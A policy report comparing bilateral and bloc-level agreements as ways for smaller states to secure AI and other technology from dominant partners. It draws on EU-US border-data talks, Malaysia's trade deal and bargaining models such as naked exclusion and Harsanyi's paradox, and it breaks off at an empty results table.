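# Bilateral and Bloc-Level Technology Agreements and the Protection of Smaller States

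## What is compared and what counts as protection

States that do not make a technology usually get it through an agreement with a state that does, and that agreement often settles how much say they have over its use. A government can negotiate alone or as part of a group that bargains as one party. Which route better protects the weaker side is an old question in fields such as aviation and nuclear inspection. It now arises for artificial intelligence because most states have no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models). They buy their models abroad, along with much of their compute (the chips and data centres that train and run those models).

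In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic, an American frontier developer, to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Any foreign ministry or hospital that relied on the models lost access because of a US government decision.

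A government that wants to make a repeat less likely can go to Washington alone, offer something the United States wants, and ask for assured access in return. Or it can join with other states first, as Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to do at Davos in January 2026. Going alone can be sensible, because groups are slow, their members want different things, and a state with something rare to sell may prefer not to share the proceeds. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, describes four strategies. A state can specialise in one part of the supply chain or hedge with AI from several countries without a treaty. If it aligns with a superpower or pools its sovereignty with others, it will eventually have to sign an agreement.

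In this report, the dominant partner in a negotiation is the party that loses least if the talks fail, and a smaller state is one that depends on that partner more than the partner depends on it. Population has little to do with this, so Germany counts as a smaller state when it needs American chips. For AI, the dominant partner is usually a home state, the state whose law and government have the most direct power over a frontier developer.

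Only two home states matter much. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Ownership is about as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China's domestic supply is small, since Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Model counts are more even. South Korea's science ministry, whose figures Brookings cites, credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. But the bar for "notable" is low, and when Dror Poleg weighted Epoch's list by training compute in August 2026, the United States and China accounted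 for nearly all of it. The home states also depend on smaller states for some inputs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and American firms also need European lithography machines and Korean memory.

### The forms an agreement can take

A *bilateral agreement* is one between two states, each negotiating for itself. Malaysia and the United States signed one in October 2025, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. They signed it at a summit of ASEAN, the bloc of Southeast Asian states to which Malaysia belongs, but ASEAN was not a party.

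A *hub-and-spoke pattern* forms when a dominant partner makes a separate agreement with each of several smaller states. In 2009 the US Department of Homeland Security began seeking access to foreign fingerprint and biographic records for use against serious crime. The EU offered to negotiate for all its members. Kenneth Propp, a former US diplomatic lawyer, recounts in *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement* (2026) that the department refused and went to the members one by one because it believed this gave it better leverage. Greece and Italy signed first, and eventually every European state in the US visa-waiver programme, which allows short visits without a visa, had its own agreement.

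In a *bloc-level agreement*, a group of states negotiates as one party, and one text binds them all. The EU and the United States have several, including the Umbrella Agreement, which sets safeguards for personal data that the two sides exchange for law enforcement.

A *framework with national agreements* falls between these. The bloc-level text sets minimum terms, and each member settles the details with the partner. The current example began in February 2022, when Washington told every country in the visa-waiver programme to conclude a bilateral "Enhanced Border Security Partnership" that would open national biometric records to US border screening. This time the EU negotiated as a bloc, and talks on a framework ended on 23 July 2026. According to Biometric Update's *EU sends US biometric border-sharing deal to Council as deadline looms*, the framework limits automated queries to travellers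 whom an authority has reason to consider a "serious and genuine risk", and requires some link between the traveller and the country whose records are searched. National agreements name the databases and cap the number of queries, and no data can be transferred under the framework alone. At the end of September, the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, and the European Parliament had yet to approve the framework, according to the European Parliament's *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026).

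The loosest form is the *open declaration*, which other states can sign after the first group. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Qatar and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind AI. It falls under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the US official in charge, Jacob Helberg, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission (the EU's executive) to sign within a week. The declaration is not legally binding, and Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* notes that it allots no money or production capacity.

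In practice, these categories overlap. When the EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, Germany and Greece also joined in their own names at the same ceremony (ABC Color, *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece*, 2026), so both countries belong to the initiative individually as well as through the bloc.

### Outside options, mandates and side deals

Three terms from the study of bargaining come up in every field where states have tried both bilateral and bloc-level agreements, and the border-data talks illustrate all three.

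An *outside option* is what a party gets if it walks away. For an EU member, walking away from the border-data talks would put visa-free travel to the United States at risk, and Propp expects that members "ultimately will do what is necessary" to keep it. Washington had a milder alternative, because it could return to the members one at a time, as it had in 2009. The side with the better alternative can more easily refuse a deal, and this matters more than size as such. A bloc helps its members by worsening the dominant partner's outside option. If they hold together, that partner can no longer count on making deals with them separately.

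A *mandate* is the authority and instructions that a bloc's members give their negotiator. In December 2025 the member governments adopted the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2640* (2025), which authorised border-data talks with the United States and named the Commission as negotiator. They attached directives on what to seek and assigned a working party of national officials for the Commission to consult. The Commission also had to report back whenever the Council asked. This protects members against a negotiator who gives away something they care about, but agreeing a mandate takes time. This one came nearly four years after the American demand of February 2022, and the members invited the Commission to propose it only in June 2024, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2025).

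A *side deal* is a separate agreement that the dominant partner offers to one member to weaken the common position. The member that accepts may benefit, while the others are left in a weaker bargaining position. EU governments saw this danger, and a leaked paper that Propp quotes called their commitment to refrain from bilateral talks during the framework negotiations "of critical strategic importance". The Council's decision adds a second safeguard by requiring members to bring any earlier bilateral arrangement on the subject into line with the framework, so an early side deal should give a member little lasting advantage.

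### Why the European Union is the usual test case

Most of the evidence on bloc bargaining comes from the EU, because it can sign treaties as a legal person and those treaties bind its members. It has concluded more than 1,000 agreements, according to the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council*. Its power to sign varies by subject, so the same states sometimes face the same partner together and sometimes apart, which helps researchers compare the two.

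In some fields, only the EU may conclude a treaty. Article 3 in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) includes the customs union, trade policy, and any agreement that may affect common EU rules or alter their scope. France, for example, could not sign its own tariff deal with Washington. In other fields, members remain free to conclude agreements as long as the EU has not legislated, as Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *External Competence of the EU* (2012) explains, and that freedom can shrink as the EU makes more law. The EU and its members conclude "mixed" agreements jointly because these cover powers that both hold. If the EU's exclusive powers do not cover the whole of an agreement, the Council can often decide whether the members sign as well. Border data involves both EU and national powers, since the EU makes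 rules on visas and data protection, while the fingerprint databases belong to the member states.

The Council takes most treaty decisions by qualified majority. Some, such as those on association agreements, need unanimity, so a single government can block them.

The Council claims on its own page that members "benefit from increased negotiating power" when they act as one. That is the point in dispute, and the Council is an interested party that offers no evidence for it there. Even if the claim is true of the EU, it may not be true of a looser group. A coalition of middle powers formed to bargain over AI would have no Council to issue a mandate and no court to hold its members to the result. It would probably lack the EU's market as well. The EU itself does not always act as one. Denmark and Ireland are outside the border-data framework because of their special positions under the treaties.

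### Six tests of protection

People who say that one route "protects" a smaller state better often mean different things. A trade ministry may mean a lower tariff, while a privacy regulator may mean a right to sue. This report uses six tests to distinguish these meanings.

1. *The terms obtained.* This covers what the state gets and what it gives, measured against its outside option. A comparison with the state's opening demands would tell us mostly how ambitious those demands were.

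2. *Equal treatment with similar states.* A framework of the EU kind scores well by design, since the same conditions apply to every participating member. Equal terms can still be poor ones. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argued from a leaked draft of the border-data text that the Commission had "significantly caved in" to American demands, in EDRi's *The EU is about to sell our most sensitive data* (2026). EDRi wrote three days before the talks closed, and the finished text does restrict automated queries, so its verdict may be too harsh on the final version. The distinction stands either way.

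3. *A say in later decisions.* Technology changes faster than treaties, so much depends on who interprets and amends the deal. The San Francisco signatories plan working groups, and the five proposals in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) include one on supply-chain cooperation and one on security. A seat in such a group is worth something, though far less than a vote. It is worth nothing when the decision falls elsewhere, for instance in the AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026.

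4. *Recourse when the partner breaks the deal.* Under the Umbrella Agreement, EU citizens gained the right to go to an American court over misuse of their data, and Congress had to pass a statute, the Judicial Redress Act, to give it to them. The Data Privacy Framework, which covers commercial data transfers, gives them only a special tribunal inside the US Department of Justice when they complain about American intelligence agencies. Both remedies serve individuals. A state that has lost access to chips would need a different kind, such as arbitration or a right to suspend its own side of the bargain.

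5. *Durability.* A deal may not outlive a change of government or an adverse court ruling. It matters which half of it goes first, the smaller state's benefits or its obligations.

6. *Freedom to leave or to deal with others.* Some agreements penalise a state for signing with the dominant partner's rivals, and some are so costly to quit that the right to leave exists only on paper.

The tests cannot be converted to a common scale. A government that mainly fears a sudden cut-off will care more about recourse and durability than about price, and could reasonably prefer a deal that a trade economist would call worse.

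Malaysia's agreement with the United States narrowly passed the test on terms but failed the test on freedom. It lowered the American tariff from 25% to 19% on goods that made up about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States, according to TrendForce's *US-Malaysia Trade Deal Declared Void* (2026). In return, Malaysia made commitments on market access, digital trade and labour standards, and its trade minister at the time conceded that the arrangement was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. Such a deal can still be better than no deal. The agreement failed on freedom because the United States could terminate it if Malaysia entered an economic arrangement, for example with China, that the United States judged harmful to its interests. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) reports that critics in Malaysia called this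 clause a "poison pill".

The agreement's durability then came into doubt. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. In mid-March Malaysia's new trade minister declared the agreement "null and void", and his government walked the statement back and then reconfirmed it within days. Neither side had issued a formal notice of termination when RANE wrote on 19 March. The Griffith account treats the ruling as removing the whole legal basis of the deal, which Malaysia had never ratified. Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US agreement on reciprocal tariffs* counters that the articles on economic security did not depend on the emergency-powers law and arguably remain intact. If Fulcrum is right, the ruling removed the tariff threat that Malaysia had made concessions to reduce, but left some of those concessions in force.

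The bilateral form may not be to blame for the poison pill. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI. As Brookings describes it, the draft treats membership of Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also joining Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a project involving only middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If it did, states that had joined a multilateral declaration would face much the same demand for exclusivity that Malaysia faced alone.

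## Bargaining models with one strong party and several weak ones

A demand for exclusivity, like the one in the draft State Department letter, does little damage if only one state accepts it. If several accept, a rival project may have too few members to be worth starting, so even the states that refused lose it. Each government's answer therefore affects the others, but a government that negotiates alone has little reason to consider that effect. Economists have modelled this problem for decades, mostly for firms and customers or employers and unions. In some models the weaker parties do better by joining forces, and in others they do better by staying apart. The arithmetic is much the same in all of them, but the results differ because they rest on different assumptions about who needs whom.

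### How the Nash solution divides a gain

Most of these models use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Two parties can create a gain by agreeing, and each falls back on its outside option if they fail. If their shares are x and y and their outside options are worth a and b, the solution is the split that maximises (x − a)(y − b), the product of their improvements over their outside options. When the parties can compensate each other in money, each receives the value of its outside option plus half of whatever remains.

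Nash derived this rule from four conditions, and it is the only rule that satisfies them all. The parties waste none of the available gains, and identical parties get identical shares. The agreement stays the same if one party's payoff is measured on a different scale, or if an option the parties would not have chosen is removed.

Suppose a chip supply deal is worth 10 in total. The dominant partner could sell the same chips elsewhere for a gain of 4, while the smaller state has no other supplier. The partner therefore gets 4 plus half of the remaining 6, for a total of 7, and the state gets 3. Neither side is a tougher negotiator in this example, so the partner does better only because it needs the deal less.

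If the state finds another supplier worth 2 to it, it gets those 2 units plus half of the 4 that remain, for a total of 4. It would also get 4 if its neighbours agreed not to buy the chips, which would cut the partner's outside option from 4 to 2. This example shows how a bloc can help its members by making the partner's alternatives worse.

Eric Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, offers an intuition for why the parties might divide the remainder equally even when one side is much larger. Whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. His model can also allow for unequal bargaining strength, which gives an unequal split. The examples below assume equal bargaining strength, so any disadvantage comes from how the parties organise the talks.

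The rule extends easily to more parties, as Ray and Vohra (2025) note. If three parties must all agree before anyone gets anything, and none has an outside option, each receives a third.

### Divide and conquer

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) explains how a monopolist could profit from getting its customers to promise not to buy from a rival, and the explanation also applies to states.

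Suppose three smaller states, A, B and C, buy AI services from one dominant partner. A rival supplier will enter the market if at least two of the three are free to buy from it. The partner proposes an exclusive agreement. Once two states sign, the rival stays away and the partner can charge all three a monopoly price. This costs each state 5, including the one that did not sign, and earns the partner 4 per state, or 12 altogether. The states lose more than the partner gains because they give up some worthwhile purchases at the higher price.

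If the three negotiate as a bloc, they will want at least 15 for their consent. The partner gains only 12, so there is no deal. In 1956 Aaron Director and Edward Levi used this kind of reasoning to argue that a seller could not profit from harmful exclusive contracts, because compensating the customers would cost too much. Rasmusen and colleagues agree that this holds if a rival can survive on a single customer. In that case any one state can bring the rival in by refusing to sign.

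Now suppose the partner makes separate public offers. It promises A and B slightly more than 5 each, payable on signature, and offers C nothing. If B signs, A's signature completes the agreement and the payment covers A's loss. If B refuses, the agreement never takes effect, but A still keeps the payment. A therefore does better by signing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. The partner pays about 10 and keeps about 2, while C loses 5. This result depends on the assumption that A and B can impose a loss on C without compensating it.

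A monopolist may be able to pay even less if its customers do not talk to each other. In an example from *Naked Exclusion*, there are 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them to produce efficiently, so the monopolist has to sign up only 86. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects no rival to appear, and so loses nothing by signing, even without payment. But if the monopolist cannot afford to buy enough customers, everyone refusing is also a stable outcome. Which outcome occurs then depends on what the customers expect of each other, and a few conversations could change it. Landeo and Spier (2009) found this effect in an experiment when the seller had to make every buyer the same offer.

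#### Approaching the states in turn

The partner does best if it approaches the states one after another, in public, and treats each answer as final. Working backwards from the last state shows why.

1. *C decides last.* Its signature matters only if exactly one of the others has signed. C then wants 5, and the partner will pay that to gain 12, so the agreement goes through.

2. *B decides after A has signed.* B can foresee that if it refuses, the partner will pay C instead. B would then lose 5 and receive nothing. It does better to accept any payment, however small.

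3. *B decides after A has refused.* The partner now needs both B and C, and each wants 5. The total of 10 is still less than 12, so the partner pays it and the agreement goes through.

4. *A decides first.* A can see that the agreement will take effect whether it signs or not, so it signs for almost nothing. That puts B in the position described in step 2, and B does the same. The partner never needs to approach C.

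The three states have lost a total of 15 and received almost nothing, while the partner keeps nearly all of its 12. Each state chose sensibly given what it expected the others to do.

A gives in because the partner could afford to pay both B and C instead. Suppose the agreement were worth only 9 to the partner. If A refused, the partner would not pay 10 for B and C, and the plan would fail, so A can insist on 5. Once A has signed, B knows that the partner can afford C, so B signs for almost nothing. The partner has spent 5 to gain 9, whereas simultaneous offers of 5 each would have cost more than the agreement was worth. Sequential offers work until the partner's gain falls below 5, when even a single decisive signature is too expensive.

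Larger groups can be easier to divide. Rasmusen and colleagues describe a case with 100 customers, of whom 90 must sign. Each would lose 14 from monopoly and bring the monopolist 10. Buying 90 signatures would cost 1,260, more than the total profit of 1,000. Once the monopolist has paid 70 customers, however, it gains by paying 20 more, at a cost of 280, to secure the 300 still at stake. The remaining 30 can see this, so they sign for nothing. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of the analysis in 2000 and showed that, with enough customers, excluding the rival may cost almost nothing. In the experiments reported in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, however, exclusion cost sellers a substantial amount.

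In their reply, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the improvement but repeated that such exclusion is normally unprofitable. It requires special conditions, including a minimum size that a supplier must reach before it can operate. Frontier AI plausibly meets this condition, since a developer has to recover the cost of training a model from many customers. By contrast, a state that rents computing power by the hour could probably find a small rival supplier without its neighbours' help.

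#### What can stop it

The step-by-step strategy depends on what each state can see of the others' dealings with the dominant partner. Rasmusen and colleagues show that if buyers do not know who has already signed or where they stand in the queue, the result is the same as if the seller had approached everyone at once. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, find that divide and conquer fails when buyers cannot observe each other's offers, at least under certain assumptions about what a buyer infers from an unexpected offer. A dominant partner using this strategy would therefore want to publicize the first agreements it signs.

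The states can also protect themselves with binding promises, and they do not all have to take part. If B and C commit to refuse, the partner cannot collect two signatures, and A is safe as well. An informal promise is much weaker, because once A has signed, B will worry that C is about to break its word and may break its own first. Given this risk, the EU's two safeguards against side deals in the border-data talks make sense.

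A strong party can split a group by buying signatures, but *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) also discusses sabotaging communication between the members and imposing penalties on them. The paper uses two standard games. In a *stag hunt*, everyone does best if all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst, so an outsider only has to make the players doubt that the others will cooperate. In a *repeated prisoners' dilemma*, each player would gain in the short run by defecting but holds back for fear of losing later cooperation, so the outsider has to make defection attractive enough to outweigh that fear.

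The American demand for border data looks more like a threatened penalty than an offer to buy, since a state that refused risked losing its visa-free travel whatever its neighbours did. A bloc helps less against such a threat, because the stronger party can carry it out against one member at a time. It helps only if the members are willing to respond together, for example by requiring visas from Americans throughout the bloc.

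A strong party can divide a group even without an exclusive contract. In *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, Spier and Che model one defendant facing many plaintiffs when going to court has fixed costs. The defendant divides the plaintiffs, and they settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. The problem gets worse when there are more plaintiffs and when the defendant makes its offers in sequence. Middle powers that planned to share the cost of their own AI model would be vulnerable in a similar way, because each state that left for an American offer would raise the cost for the rest.

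### Replaceable and indispensable members

In the exclusivity example, the partner wants the states to accept something harmful. In many negotiations, the states instead have something to sell, and the outcome depends on whether the partner can manage without any one of them. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models this with a firm and two groups of workers who decide before wage talks whether to organise jointly or separately. The workers form one union if the firm can substitute one group for the other, and two if the groups complement each other in production.

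Suppose the partner needs one site for a data centre, and either of two states could provide it. The site is worth 10 to the partner. If the states negotiate separately, the partner enters each set of talks expecting to reach agreement in the other. A second site would add nothing, so there is no gain to split, and each state gets 0. If the states negotiate together, the partner cannot get a site without them. The two sides split the gain equally, so the states receive 5 between them, or 2.5 each.

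Now suppose the partner needs both states, because one makes the lenses for a machine and the other makes the lasers. The partner pays neither unless both deliver, so if the talks with either state fail, everyone gets nothing. If both talks succeed, each state receives its payment and the partner keeps 10 minus both payments. The partner and each state split the gain from their talks equally, so each state's payment must equal what the partner keeps. All three parties therefore end with 3.33 each. The two states together get 6.67, compared with the 5 they would have got by negotiating jointly.

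The split depends heavily on the terms of payment. If the partner had to pay the laser state even when its talks with the lens state collapsed, it would treat that payment as lost and bargain with the lens state over the full 10, and the lens state would get 5. By the same reasoning, the laser state would also get 5, leaving the partner with nothing. No sensible partner would agree to that, which is one reason to expect conditional contracts when every part is essential.

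Many real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a deal with only one of the states is worth v to the partner, deals with both are worth 10, and neither contract depends on the other. Each state then adds 10 − v to what the other already provides, and receives half of that. Together the states get 10 − v from separate talks and 5 from joint talks.

| Partner's gain from one state alone (v) | Both states' total, separate talks | Both states' total, joint talks |
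|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |

A bloc therefore helps *replaceable* members, whose contribution the partner can mostly get from the others, but it can hurt *indispensable* members, without whom most of the gain disappears. The Netherlands is close to indispensable for advanced lithography, whereas many countries could offer land and electricity for a data centre.

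A group has more trouble bargaining as a bloc when only some of its members are replaceable. Suppose the partner needs machines that only state X makes and a site that either Y or Z can provide, and it pays nobody until it has both. In separate talks, Y and Z get 0 because each is replaceable, and X and the partner get 5 each. If all three states form a bloc, they get 5 to share. X would get 5 on its own, so it loses if Y or Z receives anything.

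If Y and Z form a bloc without X, the pair becomes indispensable too. X, the pair and the partner then get 3.33 each. Y and Z gain at the expense of both the partner and X, so X might prefer to help the partner keep them apart. This suggests that states offering much the same thing have the strongest reason to form a bloc, even though "middle-power coalition" usually refers to a group with varied strengths. A varied group may still be worth forming if its members can build something together that none could build alone, because this also improves their outside option.

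Upmann and Müller (2014), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, reach a related conclusion when bargaining power differs between the parties. At least one of their two groups of workers benefits from having its own union, and in some cases both do, so they consider a joint union rather unstable. That view seems too pessimistic for the two identical sites above, where both sellers gain from staying together, but it fits groups with one clearly stronger member better.

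A state may also lose its bargaining power if the stronger partner pays for a second source, which makes the state replaceable. A state that expects this should perhaps join a bloc while the others still value its membership, even if it could do better alone for a few more years.

### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

The lens and laser case is an example of a puzzle the economist John Harsanyi described in 1977. Three parties can divide a total of 1 if they all agree. If each bargains separately, each gets 1/3. If two of them merge and bargain as one, the merged pair gets half and the outsider gets the other half. Each member of the pair then ends up with 1/4, while the outsider's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though it has done nothing.

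In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga get the same numbers with a different rule, the *Owen value*. Under this rule, the parties arrive one at a time, with the members of a bloc always next to each other. Whoever arrives last completes the agreement and takes the whole gain, and the Owen value is each party's average gain over all the possible orders. With three separate parties, each comes last a third of the time. When two form a bloc, the outsider comes last half the time and each bloc member a quarter of the time.

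The effect grows with the number of parties. If a dominant partner needs the consent of ten smaller states and all eleven bargain separately, each gets about 9%. If the ten merge, the partner's share rises to 50% and each state's falls to 5%. The example assumes that every small state has a veto it would give up by merging. This is seldom true in practice, because a dominant partner can usually leave some states out. Where it is true, as in a treaty that cannot enter into force without every signature, merging could be a real mistake.

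#### The "right to talk"

Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues attribute the joint bargaining paradox to a merger turning several "rights to talk" into one. Their *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* treats a coalition as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. Forming a coalition does not benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but it can benefit them in other situations. Their *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* describes one such situation, in which two cable operators each negotiate with a broadcaster in a separate market. Merging the operators can increase their bargaining power even though neither set of negotiations depends on the other.

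Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines a right to talk as a chance to make the proposal on which the others vote. In his model, each bloc first draws a member at random to propose a division of the gain. If the bloc's other members accept the proposal, it enters a second draw, which decides whose proposal the remaining blocs will vote on. If those blocs reject it, the parties may try again, or the proposing bloc may drop out with only what its members can get alone.

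In an earlier version of the model, a bloc of ten had the same chance in the second draw as a single state. Vidal-Puga makes the chance proportional to the number of members, so in the three-party example above, a merged pair now proposes two times out of three. The weighting he derives in the published version, Vidal-Puga (2012), gives the pair 2/3 of the gain, or 1/3 each, so they no longer lose by merging. He also shows there that the paradox disappears for all *convex* games, in which a party adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one.

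Vidal-Puga also tests the change on an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which two of three parties consider merging. Each is worth 1 on its own. If the two have full information about each other, they can produce 2.5 together without the third party, and merging raises each one's share from 1.22 to 1.25. If they hide information from each other, they can produce at most 2 together, the same as separately, and merging lowers each one's share from 1.135 to 1.125. When proposal chances are proportional to size, merging instead raises that share to 1.167.

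The example is useful even to a reader who doubts that proposal chances would ever work this way. Under the original rule, merging helped the pair when they could do something worthwhile without the third party and hurt them when they could not. A joint AI project is therefore valuable to middle powers in the negotiations, even if nobody expects it to match the American models.

A real bloc may not preserve its members' rights to talk, because a dominant partner facing one negotiator will usually hear one proposal, however many governments that negotiator represents. Members keep a similar right if each must approve the result. A framework with national agreements gives each government a second chance to refuse. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga describe another loose arrangement, the party groups of the European Parliament. They say these groups make it easier for members to cooperate when everyone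 benefits, but do not commit them to a common policy.

A bloc's internal rules also affect what it asks for. Yoo and Sethi, in *Group Bargaining*, model two countries negotiating a treaty that creates winners and losers within each, and study how each group's internal bargaining rules affect both its power over the other side and the inequality among its own members. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (2023) models a group whose members disagree about what to accept and do not know how firm the other side is. All of them favour more aggressive offers than they would make alone, because they learn more about the other side from its response to a tough offer, and this reduces their disagreements. Such offers also make the talks more likely to fail. Ambitious demands in a bloc's mandate may therefore partly reflect the members' need to settle their own disagreements.

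### What three trade models add

The examples so far take the outside options as given. In *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade* (1997), the economist John McLaren shows how a small country can weaken its own outside option before talks start. Its businesses expect an agreement with a large neighbour, so they invest in producing for that market, which is hard to reverse. Each firm is too small to affect the negotiations, so none considers how its investment weakens the country's bargaining position. By the time the governments meet, going without an agreement would do the country too much harm.

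Suppose a country has an outside option of 6, the large partner has one of 0, and an agreement would be worth 10 in total. The country gets its 6 plus half of the remaining 4, which makes 8. Now suppose its firms specialise in expectation of the agreement. The agreement is then worth more, say 11, but the country's outside option has fallen to 0, so it gets only 5.5. This is less than the 6 it would have kept if nobody had expected an agreement.

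Bloc negotiations are slow. If hospitals and ministries build their systems around one American model while 27 governments agree on a mandate, the bloc's outside option gets worse every month. A quick bilateral agreement could then be better than a stronger joint position that arrives too late. Whether they negotiate alone or as a bloc, governments would reduce this problem by keeping their systems able to switch between suppliers, and they can start on that before talks begin.

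Giovanni Maggi's *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (1999) examines how trade agreements are enforced. A bilateral agreement holds only if each side can hurt the other enough to deter a breach. A weak state cannot do that alone, but other states can help if they learn of the breach and retaliate too. Maggi finds that multilateral enforcement adds most where power is unequal within pairs of states.

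Weak states cannot always deter a dominant partner by combining their punishments, because the partner can cheat them all at once. Suppose it would gain 6 by breaking its agreement with any one of three states and lose 3 from each state's retaliation. No state can deter a breach alone. If all three retaliate, the partner loses 9, which is enough to deter it from cheating only one of them. But if it cheats all three at once, it gains 18 and still loses only 9.

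Collective enforcement works better if one member can retaliate much more strongly than the others. If two of the states can each impose a loss of only 2 but the third can impose 15, the total is 19, and the strong party no longer gains even by cheating all three. For enforcement, the others most need the indispensable state, which had the least reason to join a bloc for better terms. That state would also have to be willing to retaliate over a breach that did not affect it, which the arithmetic does not guarantee.

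In *Negotiating Free Trade* (2007), Philippe Aghion, Pol Antràs and Elhanan Helpman let the leading country choose whether to negotiate with all the others at once or one after another. Its choice depends on how a first agreement affects the countries still outside. Suppose there are two other countries, B and C, and C's payoff without any agreement is 6. If a deal between the leader and B would reduce this to 3, because B's firms would take C's customers, the leader prefers to sign with B first and then offer C little more than 3. If the deal with B would instead raise C's payoff from staying out to 8, the leader prefers to negotiate with both at once, before C can benefit from that deal.

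An agreement to give one state priority for scarce chips harms other states, because they have to wait longer. An agreement that made frontier models safer could benefit states that did not sign, since they would also face less risk. If so, a home state might prefer to negotiate safety with a bloc and chip sales with individual states, and its choice of format would be weak evidence of its general attitude to smaller states.

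### What the models cannot show

The numbers in these examples are invented, and small changes to them reverse the advice. For example, divide and conquer no longer works if a rival AI supplier needs only one customer state instead of two. Nobody has a good estimate of how many governments a new frontier developer would need as customers to stay in business, or how much computing capacity a large country could obtain if one particular supplier refused to provide it.

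The theory is also weakest in the case closest to middle-power diplomacy. Ray and Vohra point out that it lacks a widely applicable account of how a group divides a gain when some of its members could form a smaller group and do something worthwhile on their own. Twelve middle powers considering a joint position are in this situation, since any five of them might build a shared data centre or accept an American offer together.

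Most of the models reduce everything a state cares about to a single payoff. This works for assessing the terms a state obtains, and Maggi's model is also of some use for assessing recourse. A seat in a working group or the freedom to sign with China later is much harder to quantify. An analyst can assign a value to either, but the result then mostly reflects that judgement.

Another difficulty is that payment may be uncertain. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2021) distinguishes between money that a leader pays up front and money that she promises to pay only if her policy passes. Governments often receive something less certain than either, as Malaysia did with its tariff cut. A state that signed early in return for a promised supply of chips could likewise lose that supply to an export-control decision while still bound by its own obligations.

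The bargaining models also treat the dominant partner as one actor. In AI, there are at least two, a government and the companies under its law, and their interests can diverge. Anthropic, for example, had no commercial reason to suspend its AI models for every customer in June 2026. A smaller state might therefore have the supplier as an ally against the supplier's own government, a possibility that none of the examples above allows for.

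Finally, the parties often do not know which example applies to them. An indispensable state must know it is indispensable before it can refuse a low offer, and its partner has an incentive to claim that a replacement is nearly ready. Governments that buy technology they cannot make may struggle to check this claim.

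## Laboratory experiments on deals offered one party at a time

The divide-and-conquer model predicts that a strong party can get its first signature for almost nothing. It assumes that people sign when they see that refusing would gain them nothing, and economists have tested this assumption with paid volunteers. In most of these experiments, one participant plays a seller and pays the others, who play buyers, to help shut out a rival.

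### One seller and two buyers in Copenhagen

Jan Boone, Wieland Müller and Sigrid Suetens ran the experiment in *Naked exclusion in the lab* at the University of Copenhagen in June 2010, with 198 students from different fields. Each game had one seller and two buyers. Each student kept the same role for 20 rounds, but a computer formed new groups each round. The instructions used neutral labels and never mentioned a rival, so the students could not have been reacting to the idea of a monopoly.

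If both buyers refused, each earned 500 points and the seller earned 50. If either one signed, each buyer earned only 165, plus any payment they had accepted, and the seller earned 500 minus what it had paid. Before any payments, a single signature reduced the buyers' combined earnings by 670 points and raised the seller's by 450. The seller could use that gain to compensate one buyer for the loss of 335 points, but not both.

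Each student played one of four versions. In the first, the seller had to offer both buyers the same payment at the same time. In the second, the offers could differ, and both buyers saw them before deciding. In the last two versions, the seller approached the buyers in turn, and the second buyer knew whether the first had signed. In one of these two versions, the second buyer also knew the size of the first offer.

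The table compares the results with the theory. "Exclusion" means that at least one buyer signed, and the cost is the total the seller then paid.

| Offers | Exclusion, predicted | Exclusion, observed | Cost, predicted | Cost, observed | Seller's average profit | Buyers' average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
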